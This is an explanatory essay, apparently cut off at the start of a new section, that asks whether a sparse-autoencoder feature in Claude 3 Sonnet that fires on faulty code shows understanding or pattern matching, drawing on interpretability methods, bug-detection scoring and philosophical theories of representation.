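# Whether a Language Model Feature That Activates on Code Bugs Shows Understanding or Pattern Matching

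## Background: features, bugs and the two answers

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Such models can also write, complete and repair computer programs, and researchers have begun to look for the internal activity that accompanies this work. In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that a pattern of activity appears in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet when it processes faulty code. When they artificially raised or lowered this activity, the model's output also changed. They connected this to "the model's understanding of bugs in code". A sceptic can accept these observations and still hold that the activity tracks only the look of text that tends to come before an error message.

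### From tokens to directions

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the training text more probable. That text includes code and terminal sessions, in which a programmer types a line and the computer responds. If the programmer calls a function that contains a misspelled variable, an error message is most likely to come next. If the spelling is right, the most likely next token is a number. A network whose internal state reflects this difference will predict better than one whose state doesn't. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) states the general rule that a model learns a distinction if it helps predict the next token and doesn't learn it otherwise. The rule doesn't determine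 which distinction the model learns, since several different ones could help predict the same error message.

Most current language models are transformers. In the description by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, the network first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and then passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result back in. The running total is the residual stream, and there is one for each token. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write it as a sum. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector after layer ℓ is

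h(ℓ) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + [a(2) + m(2)] + … + [a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)]

Here h(0) is the vector for the token by itself, a(k) is what the attention part of layer k adds, and m(k) is what its other part, the multi-layer perceptron, adds. Attention in these models carries information from the streams of earlier tokens but not later ones, while the perceptron works on each token's vector separately. The vector at a variable name in the last line of a function can therefore reflect whether any earlier line defines that name, but not anything that comes later in the text.

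Concepts may take the form of directions in this space because layers can easily read and write them that way. Each layer reads the stream by taking weighted sums of its numbers, and a weighted sum measures how far the vector extends along one direction. A later layer can therefore use one weighted sum to pick out a property that lies along a single direction, and an earlier layer can write that property by adding a vector in the same direction. The best-known early evidence came from word vectors, where roughly the same step leads from "king" to "queen" as from "man" to "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects many further cases and some exceptions, such as the circle in which several models arrange the days of the week.

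Lee and colleagues describe a case that should caution anyone looking for a "bug direction". Researchers used a linear classifier to read the state of the board from a network that had learned Othello from lists of moves. The classifier was right 62 to 75 percent of the time when it labeled stones black or white, and 99 percent of the time when it labeled them "mine" or "yours". The network had encoded the information linearly, but under a different description from the one the researchers first tried. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a direction has a definite meaning only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the property and the data. A direction that separates misspelled from correct Python at one layer may not separate faulty from correct loops in Java.

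Models also seem to use more features than the residual stream has dimensions. A space with many dimensions has room for a very large number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other. A model can use all of these directions as long as only a few are active at once, although they interfere with each other slightly. This is called superposition, and it is why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things.

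### The sparse autoencoder

To pull the overlapping directions apart, researchers train a second, smaller network on the activity of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a residual-stream vector x and tries to rewrite it as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, an encoder first computes one number for each entry i:

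fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The dot means: multiply matching numbers and add up the products. ReLU turns negative results into zero and leaves the rest alone. The number fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i at this token. A decoder then rebuilds the vector from the directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its activation, plus a constant vector b₀:

x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training looks for the weights that make the following loss small on average:

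loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes activations and pushes most of them to zero. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these networks, treats this as the standard architecture and keeps every dᵢ at length one, so the last factor drops out.

In a toy example, the stream has two numbers, x = (3, 4), and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), with b₀ at zero. Suppose the encoder's sums for the first two are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero, and the third is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 = 4.8. The decoder returns 4.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.88, 3.84), a squared error of 0.04. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.48 and the loss is 0.52. The dictionary could also have rebuilt x perfectly from d₁ and d₂, with activations 3 and 4, but the loss would have been higher, because the penalty alone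 would have been 0.70.

An SAE is trained without labels marking which texts contain bugs, and training produces a numbered list of directions. People or other models then look at the texts on which a given feature is most active and give it a name like "code error". The name is a hypothesis about the feature, and it can be wrong even if the SAE's calculations are correct. Beckmann and Queloz add that researchers still dispute whether SAEs recover the features a model really uses, because an SAE may, for example, split one concept over several features.

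### Probes and steering

A probe works in the opposite order, starting with the label. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines it as a classifier that predicts some property of the input from a model's internal representation. To build a probe for bugs, a researcher runs the model on many functions already known to be buggy or not, records the vectors, and fits a weighted sum that is high for the buggy functions and low for the others. If the probe does well on new functions, the vectors contain information that is correlated with the label.

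A probe's success is a weaker result than it sounds, because part of it may come from the probe and the data rather than the model. Belinkov describes two checks. A researcher can fit the same probe to a copy of the model with random weights, because a probe can recover a good deal even from random features. The researcher can also shuffle the labels and measure how well the probe memorises them. If a probe reaches 90 percent on the true labels and 85 percent on shuffled ones, little of its accuracy comes from the model.

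A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the property. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes an experiment in which the representation did not contain the concept. When the concept was uncorrelated with the model's main task, the probe's accuracy was about 50 percent, the correct result for an absent concept. Accuracy rose as the correlation in the data rose, although the concept was still absent. Similarly, if buggy functions in a dataset are longer than correct ones, a "bug probe" may be detecting length instead of bugs.

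Even when the information is present, the model may not use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found, using artificial data, that models encode some properties incidentally. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which an experiment on the model must then confirm.

Steering is such an experiment. The researcher changes the activity while the model runs and watches the output. To clamp feature i at a value v, the researcher replaces x with x + (v − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ and runs the later layers on the result. Clamping the third feature of the toy example at zero turns (3, 4) into (0.12, 0.16). If the output changes systematically, the activity has an effect, which no probe can establish.

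Lee and colleagues separate the two claims as the formation of a representation (from input to activity) and its use (from activity to output), and complain that the literature often conflates them. Barez and colleagues include both in their definition, which requires a feature for a concept to predict the concept's presence and be causally relevant to it. Steering also has limits. Templeton and colleagues often clamp features at several times the highest value they observed, which shows what the activity can do at extreme strength but shows less clearly what it does at normal levels. Barez and colleagues also point out that a successful intervention on one direction does not rule out that the model represents the same concept elsewhere.

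### Three kinds of bug

The word "bug" covers faults of quite different sorts. The simplest is a misspelled name:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + rihgt
```

Python runs this definition without an error, but calling `add(1, 2)` raises a NameError because no variable named `rihgt` exists. The bug is visible both in the misspelling and in the fact that nothing defines `rihgt`.

Other code fails when it runs although every word is in order:

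```python
def add(left, right):
    return left + right

add(1, "2")
```

The quotation marks make the second argument text, and Python stops with a TypeError because it can't add text to a whole number. The function and the text `"2"` are each fine on their own. To spot the bug, a reader has to follow the value from the call into the function, or at least know that Python can't add these two types.

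A silent bug produces no error message at all:

```python
def add(left, right):
    return left - right
```

Here `add(1, 2)` returns −1, and the program finishes without an error. This is a bug because the function is supposed to add, which we know only from its name, a comment, a test, or the person who asked for it. Together these make up the specification. If the function were renamed `subtract` and nothing else changed, the bug would be gone, even though the computer would perform exactly the same steps. Inspecting the running program alone therefore can't reveal this kind of bug. Tests can miss it too, since `add(5, 0)` returns 5 whether the function adds or subtracts.

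The specification also matters a little for the other two. A teacher may write `add(1, "2")` to show a class what a TypeError looks like, in which case the code does what it is meant to do. The code fails when run whatever its purpose, but whether that failure is a fault depends on what someone wanted the code to do.

### How to score a bug detector

Several of the studies below report how well a classifier tells buggy code from correct code, and their scores are easy to misread. Let tp be the number of buggy items the classifier flags, fp the number of correct items it flags by mistake, and fn the number of buggy items it misses. Precision is tp/(tp + fp), the share of alarms that are right. Recall is tp/(tp + fn), the share of bugs that the classifier catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which works out as

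F1 = 2tp / (2tp + fp + fn)

Now consider a classifier that calls everything buggy. Let p be the share of buggy items among n. Then tp = pn, fp = (1 − p)n and fn = 0, and so

F1 = 2p / (2p + 1 − p) = 2p / (1 + p)

A detector that flags every item as buggy has an F1 score of 0.667 when half the items are buggy, 0.18 when a tenth are, and 0.95 when nine tenths are. Flipping a coin scores only about 0.5 on balanced data. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a classifier with no information always gets its best expected F1 by calling every item positive. *The Dutch Draw* (2022), which derives baselines for many such scores, gives the same result.

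Suppose a detector examines 100 functions, half of them buggy, and raises 40 alarms, of which 30 are right. Its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.6, so it has some skill. Yet its F1 is 60/90, or 0.667, the same as for a detector that flags every function. An F1 near 0.67 on balanced data is therefore not evidence of skill unless one also sees the precision and recall. F1 also depends on p, the share of positive items. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a paper on sparse autoencoders, recalculates F1 for a fixed share so that results from different datasets can be compared.

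AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids both difficulties. It applies to classifiers that give each item a score, and it equals the chance that a random buggy item scores higher than a random correct one, with ties counting half. If two buggy functions score 0.9 and 0.4 and two correct ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the buggy function scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A classifier that gives everything the same score has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the share of bugs. But neither AUROC nor F1 depends on why a classifier does well, so the length probe described above could have a very high AUROC.

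### The two answers

According to the pattern-matching answer, the feature in Claude depends on surface cues that accompanied bugs in the training data. Faulty code on the internet tends to appear with odd names, a request for help or an error message underneath. A feature that adds up such cues would be active on most bugs a tester is likely to try. It would help to predict error messages, and clamping it might well make the model write one. The feature could do all this without representing what the code does. This answer assumes little, and Beckmann and Queloz, who reject it as a complete account of language models, grant that models memorise passages word for word and rely on shallow correlations.

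According to the understanding answer, the feature depends on what the code does or is for, and the rest of the model uses it accordingly, for instance to predict a failure where the code would fail or to propose a repair that restores the intended result. The main evidence for this answer is that the feature is active for many different faults. A misspelled name and a wrong type have hardly any text in common, so a feature that is active for both seems to track what they share. Beckmann and Queloz count this kind of unification, in which one internal representation covers many appearances, as a basic form of understanding, though other philosophers require more.

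The two answers predict different responses when a program's appearance doesn't match whether it works. A feature built on surface cues should respond when a program is rewritten to look strange but run as before, and should not respond when changing a single ordinary character breaks the program. A feature for faults should do the opposite.

Still, the contrast may be one of degree, because any detector whatever matches some pattern. Python itself finds `rihgt` by looking in a table of names and not finding it there. Nobody would call that a surface cue, yet it is mechanical matching all the same. Compare four detectors on the three bugs above and on a harmless function that spells `rihgt` the same way throughout:

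| Detector | `rihgt` undefined | `add(1, "2")` | `add` subtracts | `rihgt` throughout, no bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of common misspellings | alarm | none | none | false alarm |
| Check that every name has a definition | alarm | none | none | none |
| Trial run | alarm | alarm | none | none |
| Trial run, result compared with the specification | alarm | alarm | alarm | none |

Each row matches a pattern, and each successive pattern depends less on spelling and more on what the code does or should do. A feature in a language model could work at any of these levels, between them, or at several at once. Beckmann and Queloz think such mixtures are likely in language models generally. They argue that crude and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in one model, and that the useful question is which of them handles a given task. The answer for misspelled names may therefore differ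 from the answer for silent bugs.

Correctly flagging a bug doesn't show the level at which a detector works, either. A detector that only associates the word `add` with a plus sign would catch the `add` function that subtracts, without running it or understanding addition. It would miss a function called `total` that leaves out the last number in its list.

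## The code error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues looked for sophisticated features in programming text because code allows precise statements about what is correct. They had trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet's layers, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Feature 1,013,764 in the smallest dictionary activates on faulty code. They label it 1M/1013764 and call it the code error feature.

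Fewer than 300 features are active on an average token, so activity in one particular feature out of a million is rare and needs an explanation. The dictionaries' rebuilt vectors account for at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activity, but the remainder could also contain information about bugs, which no feature would show.

### What activates the feature

Templeton and colleagues began with a Python session in which someone defines `add(left, right)` with the misspelled variable `rihgt` and then calls `add(1, 2)`. The feature was active almost continuously from the misspelled word onward. To test whether it was specific to Python, they wrote the same bug in C and in Scheme, a Lisp dialect, and the feature was active there too. In C this bug prevents the program from compiling, while in Python and Scheme it causes an error only when the function is called. The paper's features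 for Python syntax, by contrast, carried over to Java to some extent but not to Haskell, and the code error feature was the only concrete example the team had found of a more abstract code feature.

All three programs contain the same letters, `rihgt`, so a detector for that misspelling would have passed as well. The researchers therefore put the word into an English request for simpler walking directions, and the feature stayed silent. This rules out a general typo detector, but not a detector for typos in code. Two further prompts contain no typo at all. One is `1 / 0`. The other is this:

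```python
def repeat(message, n):
    for _ in range(n):
        print(message)

repeat("hello", -1)
```

Templeton and colleagues describe the last line as invalid input, but Python accepts it. `range(-1)` is an empty sequence, so the loop runs zero times and the function prints nothing. The feature was active even though the line raises no error.

They then looked through passages from The Pile and Common Crawl, two large public text collections, on which the feature is active. Among them they found:

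- array overflows (reading or writing past the end of a fixed-length list)
- assertions of something false, such as 1==2
- calls that pass a string where the function needs a whole number
- divisions by zero
- additions of a string to a whole number
- writes to a null pointer, an address where a program may not store anything
- programs that end with a nonzero exit code, the usual signal to the operating system that a run failed

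The web edition of Templeton and colleagues' paper prints eight of the strongest examples, and in most of them the programmer evidently wanted the code to fail. A Lua session has a function `thisFunctionCrashes`, whose body calls `undefinedVariable`, and the passage breaks off at `stdin:`, the start of a Lua error message. A C++ example calls a method `hahahaICrash`. Another program tries to import `notAValidPythonModule`. A Lisp macro divides 1 by 0, and someone then runs a file whose name begins with `macro-error`. A Python script opens an address at badssl.com, a site that serves faulty security certificates for testing, and catches the failure. One passage writes to a null pointer inside a block labeled `unsafe`, and in a chat log a user pastes a script that waits five seconds and exits with code 1. The oddest example is a forum post that signs off with `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`, a loop that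 would run forever without producing an error.

The team concluded from this evidence that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors. They said they had not shown that it covers every form of error, and they suspected that many features represent different kinds of error.

### What happens when researchers clamp it

Templeton and colleagues also steered the model. They took a correct `add` function, followed by the call `add(1, 2)`, and held the feature at three times its maximum, meaning the highest activation in the autoencoder's training data. Instead of the right answer, 3, the model wrote a traceback, the report that Python prints when an error stops a program. Its last line was:

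```
TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'
```

Python never prints this message, because it can always add two whole numbers. The real message for `add(1, "2")` ends in `'int' and 'str'`. The steered model also made up the location in the traceback, a file `add.py` in a user's documents folder. The function came from an interactive session, for which Python gives the location as `<stdin>`. (Without steering, the model does write `<stdin>` when it predicts the error for the misspelled function.) But the traceback repeats the line `return left + right` accurately and gives the correct types for 1 and 2, so the steered model had enough information about the code to fill in the form of an error message.

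This result fits a feature that predicts an error message at least as well as one that diagnoses faults. The code contained no fault, so no correct diagnosis was possible and the experiment could not have separated the two explanations. A more informative experiment would clamp the feature upward where no computer output is expected, for example after a colleague has asked whether a function is correct. If the model then began to call correct functions wrong, the feature would do more than predict error messages.

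In another experiment, the researchers clamped the feature at −5 times its maximum while the model read the misspelled function. By default, the model correctly predicted a NameError for `rihgt`, but with the clamp it wrote 3, the result the function would have returned without the typo. This result also has several possible explanations. If the feature signals a coming error message, suppressing it leaves the numerical result as the most likely continuation. If it signals a misspelling, suppressing it may lead the later layers to treat `rihgt` as `right`. In both cases, other activity in the model must compute or recall what `add` would return for 1 and 2.

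The team then added an extra `>>>` to the prompt, the mark after which a Python user types the next line. Under the same clamp, the model wrote the function again, this time with `right` spelled correctly. A pure error-message signal doesn't obviously explain this, because the model was now writing code rather than a response from Python. But the repair was easy, since the correct name appears in the function's first line, and a model that copied the definition while avoiding odd spellings would produce the same text. Programmers also usually retype a function after something has gone wrong, so some trace of the fault may have survived elsewhere in the model. Templeton and colleagues call the example "somewhat delicate" because the rewriting depends on details of the prompt, but they think the fact that it happens at all points to a deep connection with the model's understanding of bugs.

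These clamps are far outside the feature's normal range. If M is the feature's maximum activation, setting the feature to zero moves the residual stream by at most M along the feature's direction. Setting it to −5M moves the stream by 5M where the feature was inactive and by 6M where it was at its maximum. So even where the feature is strongest, five sixths of the change goes beyond removing it. The autoencoder itself can never produce a negative activation, because it uses a ReLU. The researchers suspect that they need such large values because they change only one feature, while several related ones are normally active together. If so, the code error feature is one of several that affect how the model handles faulty code.

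The clamp also applies at every token in the prompt and the output, so it could change how the model processes `rihgt`, what it writes afterward, or both. Clamping the feature only on the misspelled word in one run, and only on the last token of the prompt in another, would help separate these effects.

Some evidence suggests that the feature steers the model better than a direction computed from a few examples. Templeton and colleagues averaged the model's activity on a handful of positive examples, subtracted the average for negative ones, and steered with the difference. In two of seven cases, this worked about as well as the feature did. In the other five, which included code errors, only the feature gave useful results. However, they had chosen the seven cases because feature steering already worked there, and they tuned the strength of the example-based directions by hand.

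Another result suggests that the model may represent "an error occurs" separately from "the programmer makes a mistake". The same dictionary contains a feature for unsafe code, 1M/570621. When the researchers clamped it at five times its maximum, the model wrote a C program that reserves one byte too few for a string and never frees the memory. Such a program may well run and print the right text. Raising the code error feature instead made the model write an error message. However, the prompts differed. In the code error test, the natural continuation after `add(1, 2)` was Python's output, so the model had no reason to write code of its own.

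### Five readings of the same results

At least five properties could explain why the feature is active where it is:

1. **Spelling:** the code contains odd spelling.
2. **Message:** an error message is coming.
3. **Likeness:** the code resembles code that people call buggy.
4. **Failure:** the code will fail when it runs.
5. **Purpose:** the code doesn't do what it is for.

The feature is a bug detector in the full sense, which includes silent bugs, only if the purpose reading is correct. The table compares each reading with the results. "Fits" means the reading predicts what the researchers observed, "fails" means it predicts otherwise, and "open" means that whether the reading fits depends on something they don't report.

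| Example and result | Spelling | Message | Likeness | Failure | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `rihgt` in Python, C and Scheme: active | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| `rihgt` in English prose: silent | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| `1 / 0` and other divisions by zero: active | fails | fits | fits | fits | open |
| `repeat("hello", -1)`: active | fails | open | fits | fails | open |
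| String passed or added in place of a number: active | fails | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Array overflow: active | fails | open | fits | open | fits |
| Assertion that 1==2: active | fails | fits | fits | fits | open |
| Write to a null pointer in an `unsafe` block: active | fails | fits | fits | fits | fails |
| `exit 1` in a chat log: active | fails | open | open | open | fails |
| `thisFunctionCrashes`, `hahahaICrash`, `notAValidPythonModule`, macro error: active | fails | fits | fits | fits | fails |
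| Test address with a bad certificate, failure caught: active | fails | open | open | open | fails |
| `REPEAT UNTIL 0==1`: active | fails | fails | open | open | open |
| Clamped at 3× on correct code: invented traceback | open | fits | fits | fits | open |
| Clamped at −5× on faulty code: prints 3 | fits | fits | fits | fits | fits |
| Clamped at −5× with an extra `>>>`: retypes the function correctly | fits | open | fits | fits | fits |

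The spelling reading is clearly too narrow. The top two rows, though striking, don't favor any of the five readings over the others. The English sentence has a typo, but it isn't code, will not run and produces no error message, so under all five readings the feature should stay inactive on it.

Code that its author wrote to fail is a problem for the purpose reading, because a function named `thisFunctionCrashes` does what its author intended when it crashes. One can answer that a deliberate error is still an error, much as a misspelled word in a spelling lesson is still misspelled. This defense works, but it changes the claim, because the feature would then stand for things going wrong when code runs, whether or not anybody made a mistake.

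`repeat("hello", -1)` is the best evidence against the failure reading, because the call runs without failing. It is also the best evidence for the purpose reading, since a person who asks for −1 repetitions has probably made a mistake. The message reading could still be right if Claude wrongly predicted an error at that point. Templeton and colleagues do not report what the model would have written next, which would have settled the question for this example.

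The test prompts share a weakness. Each coding prompt ends with a command whose output is still to come: a function call, a division, or an instruction to compile the C program. In nearly all of them, a bug therefore occurs together with an upcoming error message. However, the feature is already active at `rihgt` inside the Python definition, where the next thing in the text is a new line and the error can only follow a later call. This counts against the simplest version of the view that the feature predicts error messages, because it would have to predict the message several lines ahead.

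The likeness reading has no "fails" in its column, partly because it is so loose. Almost any example a researcher would try resembles something that people call buggy. The strongest dataset examples do give it some positive support, since they are full of words like "crashes", "not valid", "bad" and "error". A simple way to measure how much these words matter would be to rename `thisFunctionCrashes` to `thisFunctionWorks`, leave the faulty body alone, and see how far the activation drops. The words can't be the whole explanation, since the feature also activates on `1 / 0`, which contains none of them.

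### A function that runs and returns the wrong value

None of these examples is a well-formed function that runs to the end and returns a wrong value. `repeat` comes closest, but the function itself is fine and only the call is odd. This is a serious gap, because silent bugs are where the purpose reading differs most clearly from its rivals. The basic comparison needs four kinds of code:

| | Does what it is for | Doesn't do what it is for |
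|---|---|---|
| **Raises no error** | `add` returns `left + right` | `add` returns `left - right` |
| **Raises an error** | a lesson calls `add(1, "2")` to show a TypeError | `add` returns `left + rihgt` |

A feature for failure would be active in the bottom row, and a feature for purpose would be active in the right-hand column. The published tests mainly compare the top left cell with the bottom right one. The two features would behave alike in that comparison, because neither would be active in the top left cell and both would be active in the bottom right.

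The word `add` next to a minus sign may itself look suspicious, so a careful test would not rely on such pairs. Suppose a researcher writes two descriptions, D₁ ("return the sum of all the numbers") and D₂ ("return the sum of all the numbers except the last"), and two function bodies, B₁ (`return sum(xs)`) and B₂ (`return sum(xs[:-1])`). Every description appears with every body. D₁ with B₁ and D₂ with B₂ are correct, while the two crossed pairs are silent bugs. If a(D, B) is the feature's value at the end of the function, the effect of a mismatch is

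I = ½ [a(D₁, B₂) + a(D₂, B₁) − a(D₁, B₁) − a(D₂, B₂)]

Suppose the feature only added cues from the description to cues from the body, so that a(D, B) = u(D) + w(B). Then I = ½ [u(D₁) + w(B₂) + u(D₂) + w(B₁) − u(D₁) − w(B₁) − u(D₂) − w(B₂)] = 0, so no cue in the description alone or in the body alone can make I differ from zero. The researcher should use the values before ReLU sets negative ones to zero, because that cutoff could make I nonzero even if the cues only add. For example, if the correct pairs gave 0.2 and 0.4 and the crossed pairs 2.1 and 1.9, I would be 1.7.

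The description has to come before the function because attention carries information only forward. The text should end after the function, without calling it, so that no error message would be expected next. A clearly positive I over many such sets would be hard to reconcile with the message and failure readings. It could still come from a memorized link between the phrase "except the last" and `[:-1]`, so the sets should include unusual tasks that the model is unlikely to have seen.

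A value near zero would be harder to interpret. It would show that this feature doesn't detect silent bugs, but Templeton and colleagues mention many error features, and others might detect them. The model might also detect them only in layers above the middle one. The middle layer does seem to contain some of the necessary information, since another feature there, described in the same paper, tracks whether a function performs addition.

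### Specificity and sensitivity

A feature's name makes two promises. When the feature is active, the thing it is named after should be there, which Templeton and colleagues call specificity. When the thing is there, the feature should be active, which they call sensitivity. For a bug feature, specificity corresponds to precision and sensitivity to recall. (In medicine, "specificity" has another meaning, the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears.)

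A feature can have perfect specificity but poor sensitivity. Suppose 1,000 programs have bugs, of which 300 crash and 700 return wrong values without an error. If a feature is active on all 300 that crash and on no other programs, its specificity is 100 percent because every program that activates it has a bug. Its sensitivity is only 30 percent because it misses the other 700. Someone who checked only the programs that activate it would conclude that it detects bugs in general, when it detects only crashes.

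Templeton and colleagues measured specificity for four features with simple meanings: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular monuments and transit infrastructure. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations of each feature by how well the text matched the feature's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations scored high for all four features, and weaker ones scored lower. They also applied the rubric to a random sample of features, which scored better than single neurons did. They report no such scores for the code error feature, and their evidence that it is specific comes from their own reading of examples.

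"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports no systematic measurement of sensitivity, meaning how reliably a feature activates when its concept is present. The paper explains that generating unbiased texts about a concept is difficult, and that a feature may represent something narrower than its label. As a basic check, the researchers took the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active one on average in every case. The handmade prompts with `rihgt`, `1 / 0` and `repeat` are a small sensitivity test of the code error feature, but the paper doesn't give the number of faulty programs tried or the number on which the feature did not activate. The dataset examples can't show how many bugs the feature misses, because the researchers found them by looking where it was already active.

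Later work suggests that high sensitivity can't be assumed. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had language models write new texts with the same properties as those that activate a feature, then tested whether the feature activated on them. Many features that looked easy to interpret often failed to activate, though human raters confirmed that the new texts resembled the old ones. Average sensitivity also fell as the dictionaries grew, in all seven types of autoencoder they tested.

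For code, a researcher could improve on this method by running every generated program and recording whether it fails. But if all of a feature's known examples crash, a language model that imitates them will write more programs that crash, and the feature could score very well without being tested on silent bugs. The researcher would have to get those from another source, such as programs that run but fail their tests.

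In larger dictionaries, one broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in a dictionary with 1 million entries, two in one with 4 million and eleven in one with 34 million. They don't report whether the code error feature also splits. If it splits into separate features for undefined names, wrong types and forbidden addresses, the case for a single representation that unites many kinds of fault is weaker, because the unity would depend partly on the size of the dictionary. The case is stronger if a broad error feature persists alongside the narrow ones.

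### Strong examples and weak activity

Critics of the paper object to naming features after the texts on which they are most active, because most of a feature's activity may be much weaker and occur on other kinds of text. Suppose a feature is active on 10,000 tokens but exceeds half its maximum on only 100. Even if all 100 are in bugs, the name may describe only one percent of the tokens on which the feature is active.

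The paper's data show that this is a real concern. All four features with specificity scores became less specific as their activity weakened. The transit feature, for example, activates weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. The researchers suggest that weak activity might reflect low confidence, loosely related ideas, interference from other features, or faults in the autoencoder. They also say that a feature's label may be slightly wrong in a way that becomes visible only at low activity levels.

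*Scaling Monosemanticity* considers the lower specificity of weak activations a limited problem, because the largest activations have the most effect on what the model does. Setting very weak activations to zero can also make a feature more specific without making the reconstruction much worse. But one of the paper's experiments shows that activation strength is a poor guide to which features matter most. When the model had to name the capital of the state where the basketball player Kobe Bryant played, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten whose removal changed the answer most. That comparison is between different features, so it doesn't show that a single feature matters as much at low levels as at high ones.

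Nearly all the published evidence on the code error feature comes from the top of its activation range. The printed dataset examples are among the strongest, and the clamping experiments push the feature several times beyond its maximum. The feature could also activate weakly on small flaws, unusual inputs, code that handles exceptions, or discussions of debugging. A fair description would sample activations in proportion to how often they occur. The feature browser that accompanies the paper instead samples from bands of equal width between zero and the maximum, so it includes weak examples but doesn't show how common they are compared with strong ones.

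Descriptions of the feature have also varied. Templeton and colleagues conclude in one place that it represents errors in code, and elsewhere say it is active on "bugs and exceptions". For the general public, Anthropic described it as responding to bugs in computer code. An exception is an event that happens while a program runs. A programmer may intend it, and many bugs never cause one. The description for the general public is the simplest of the three, but the deliberately crashing examples fit it least well.

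### Similar features in later models

Research from 2025 reports related directions in other language models but does not replicate this feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes directions that predict whether a model's code will contain errors and proposes using them as alarms for developers. Directions from base models, which have only learned to predict text, kept their effect after the models were trained to follow instructions. This makes it less surprising that Templeton and colleagues found working features in a finished assistant using autoencoders trained on ordinary text without any chat dialogues. Constant steering had a corruption rate of 14.66 percent, so the paper recommends steering only when the alarm signals an error. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (2025) tests features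 from two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, as bug detectors.

It is not known whether the Claude models of 2025 and 2026 contain a counterpart to the code error feature. The number 1,013,764 identifies the feature only in one dictionary for one model, so nobody can look it up in a newer one. Researchers would have to train a new autoencoder, search it with faulty and correct programs, and repeat the steering. Outsiders can't do this for Claude without Anthropic's help because its models are proprietary. Anyone could try it on an open model, and could include silent bugs from the beginning.

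## What would make the feature stand for bugs

The code error feature is active on `repeat("hello", -1)`, although Python runs that line without an error. This activation is a mistake if the feature stands for code that will fail, but correct if it stands for something broader, such as code with a suspicious value in it. A complete list of the inputs that activate the feature wouldn't settle which it stands for, because the list would be the same either way. Settling it requires a standard that separates correct activations from mistaken ones. Philosophers have proposed several such standards for the inner states of people and animals, and some have recently adapted them to language models.

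### Correlation and the problem of error

The simplest proposal is that a state stands for whatever it is correlated with. The philosopher Fred Dretske started from natural indicators, such as smoke, which indicates fire. A feature that is active mostly when code is faulty would indicate bugs in the same way. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this kind of correlation as mutual information. For a state R and a property z, it is

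I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the entropy of z, the average surprise at learning whether z is present. H(z | R) is the average surprise that remains for someone who already knows R.

Suppose a researcher examines 1,000 passages of code, of which 100 contain a bug and another 20 are harmless but look odd. The feature is active on 80 of the buggy passages, on all 20 odd ones and on nothing else. For the property "has a bug", H(z) is 0.47 bits and H(z | R) is 0.21 bits, so the feature carries 0.26 bits of information about bugs. For the property "has a bug or looks odd", the same calculation gives 0.53 − 0.14 = 0.39 bits.

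By this measure, "has a bug or looks odd" is the better description of what the feature stands for, and the 20 false alarms count as correct. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If something else activates a state, one can add it to the state's meaning with an "or", so no response ever has to count as an error.

Dretske's own notion of information is stricter, but it doesn't help here because, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out, it is factive. A state carries the information that there is a bug only if there is one. If standing for something meant carrying information in this sense, no state could ever be wrong. Another problem with mutual information, which Yetman notes, is that it is symmetric. Bugs carry as much information about the feature as the feature carries about bugs, yet nobody thinks that a bug stands for a feature.

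Fodor's solution was to compare how bugs and harmless oddities are each linked to a state. If oddities activate the state only because bugs do, and bugs would activate it even if oddities didn't, then the state stands for bugs, and its activations on oddities are errors. This test is hard to apply to a trained network because both links may depend on the same weights, so cutting one would probably damage the other.

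Beckmann and Queloz describe a more general doubt about correlation. A network that compresses its training text efficiently will develop internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. Faulty programs produced some of that text, so we should expect something in Claude to correlate with bugs, whether or not it stands for them.

### Selection and the frog

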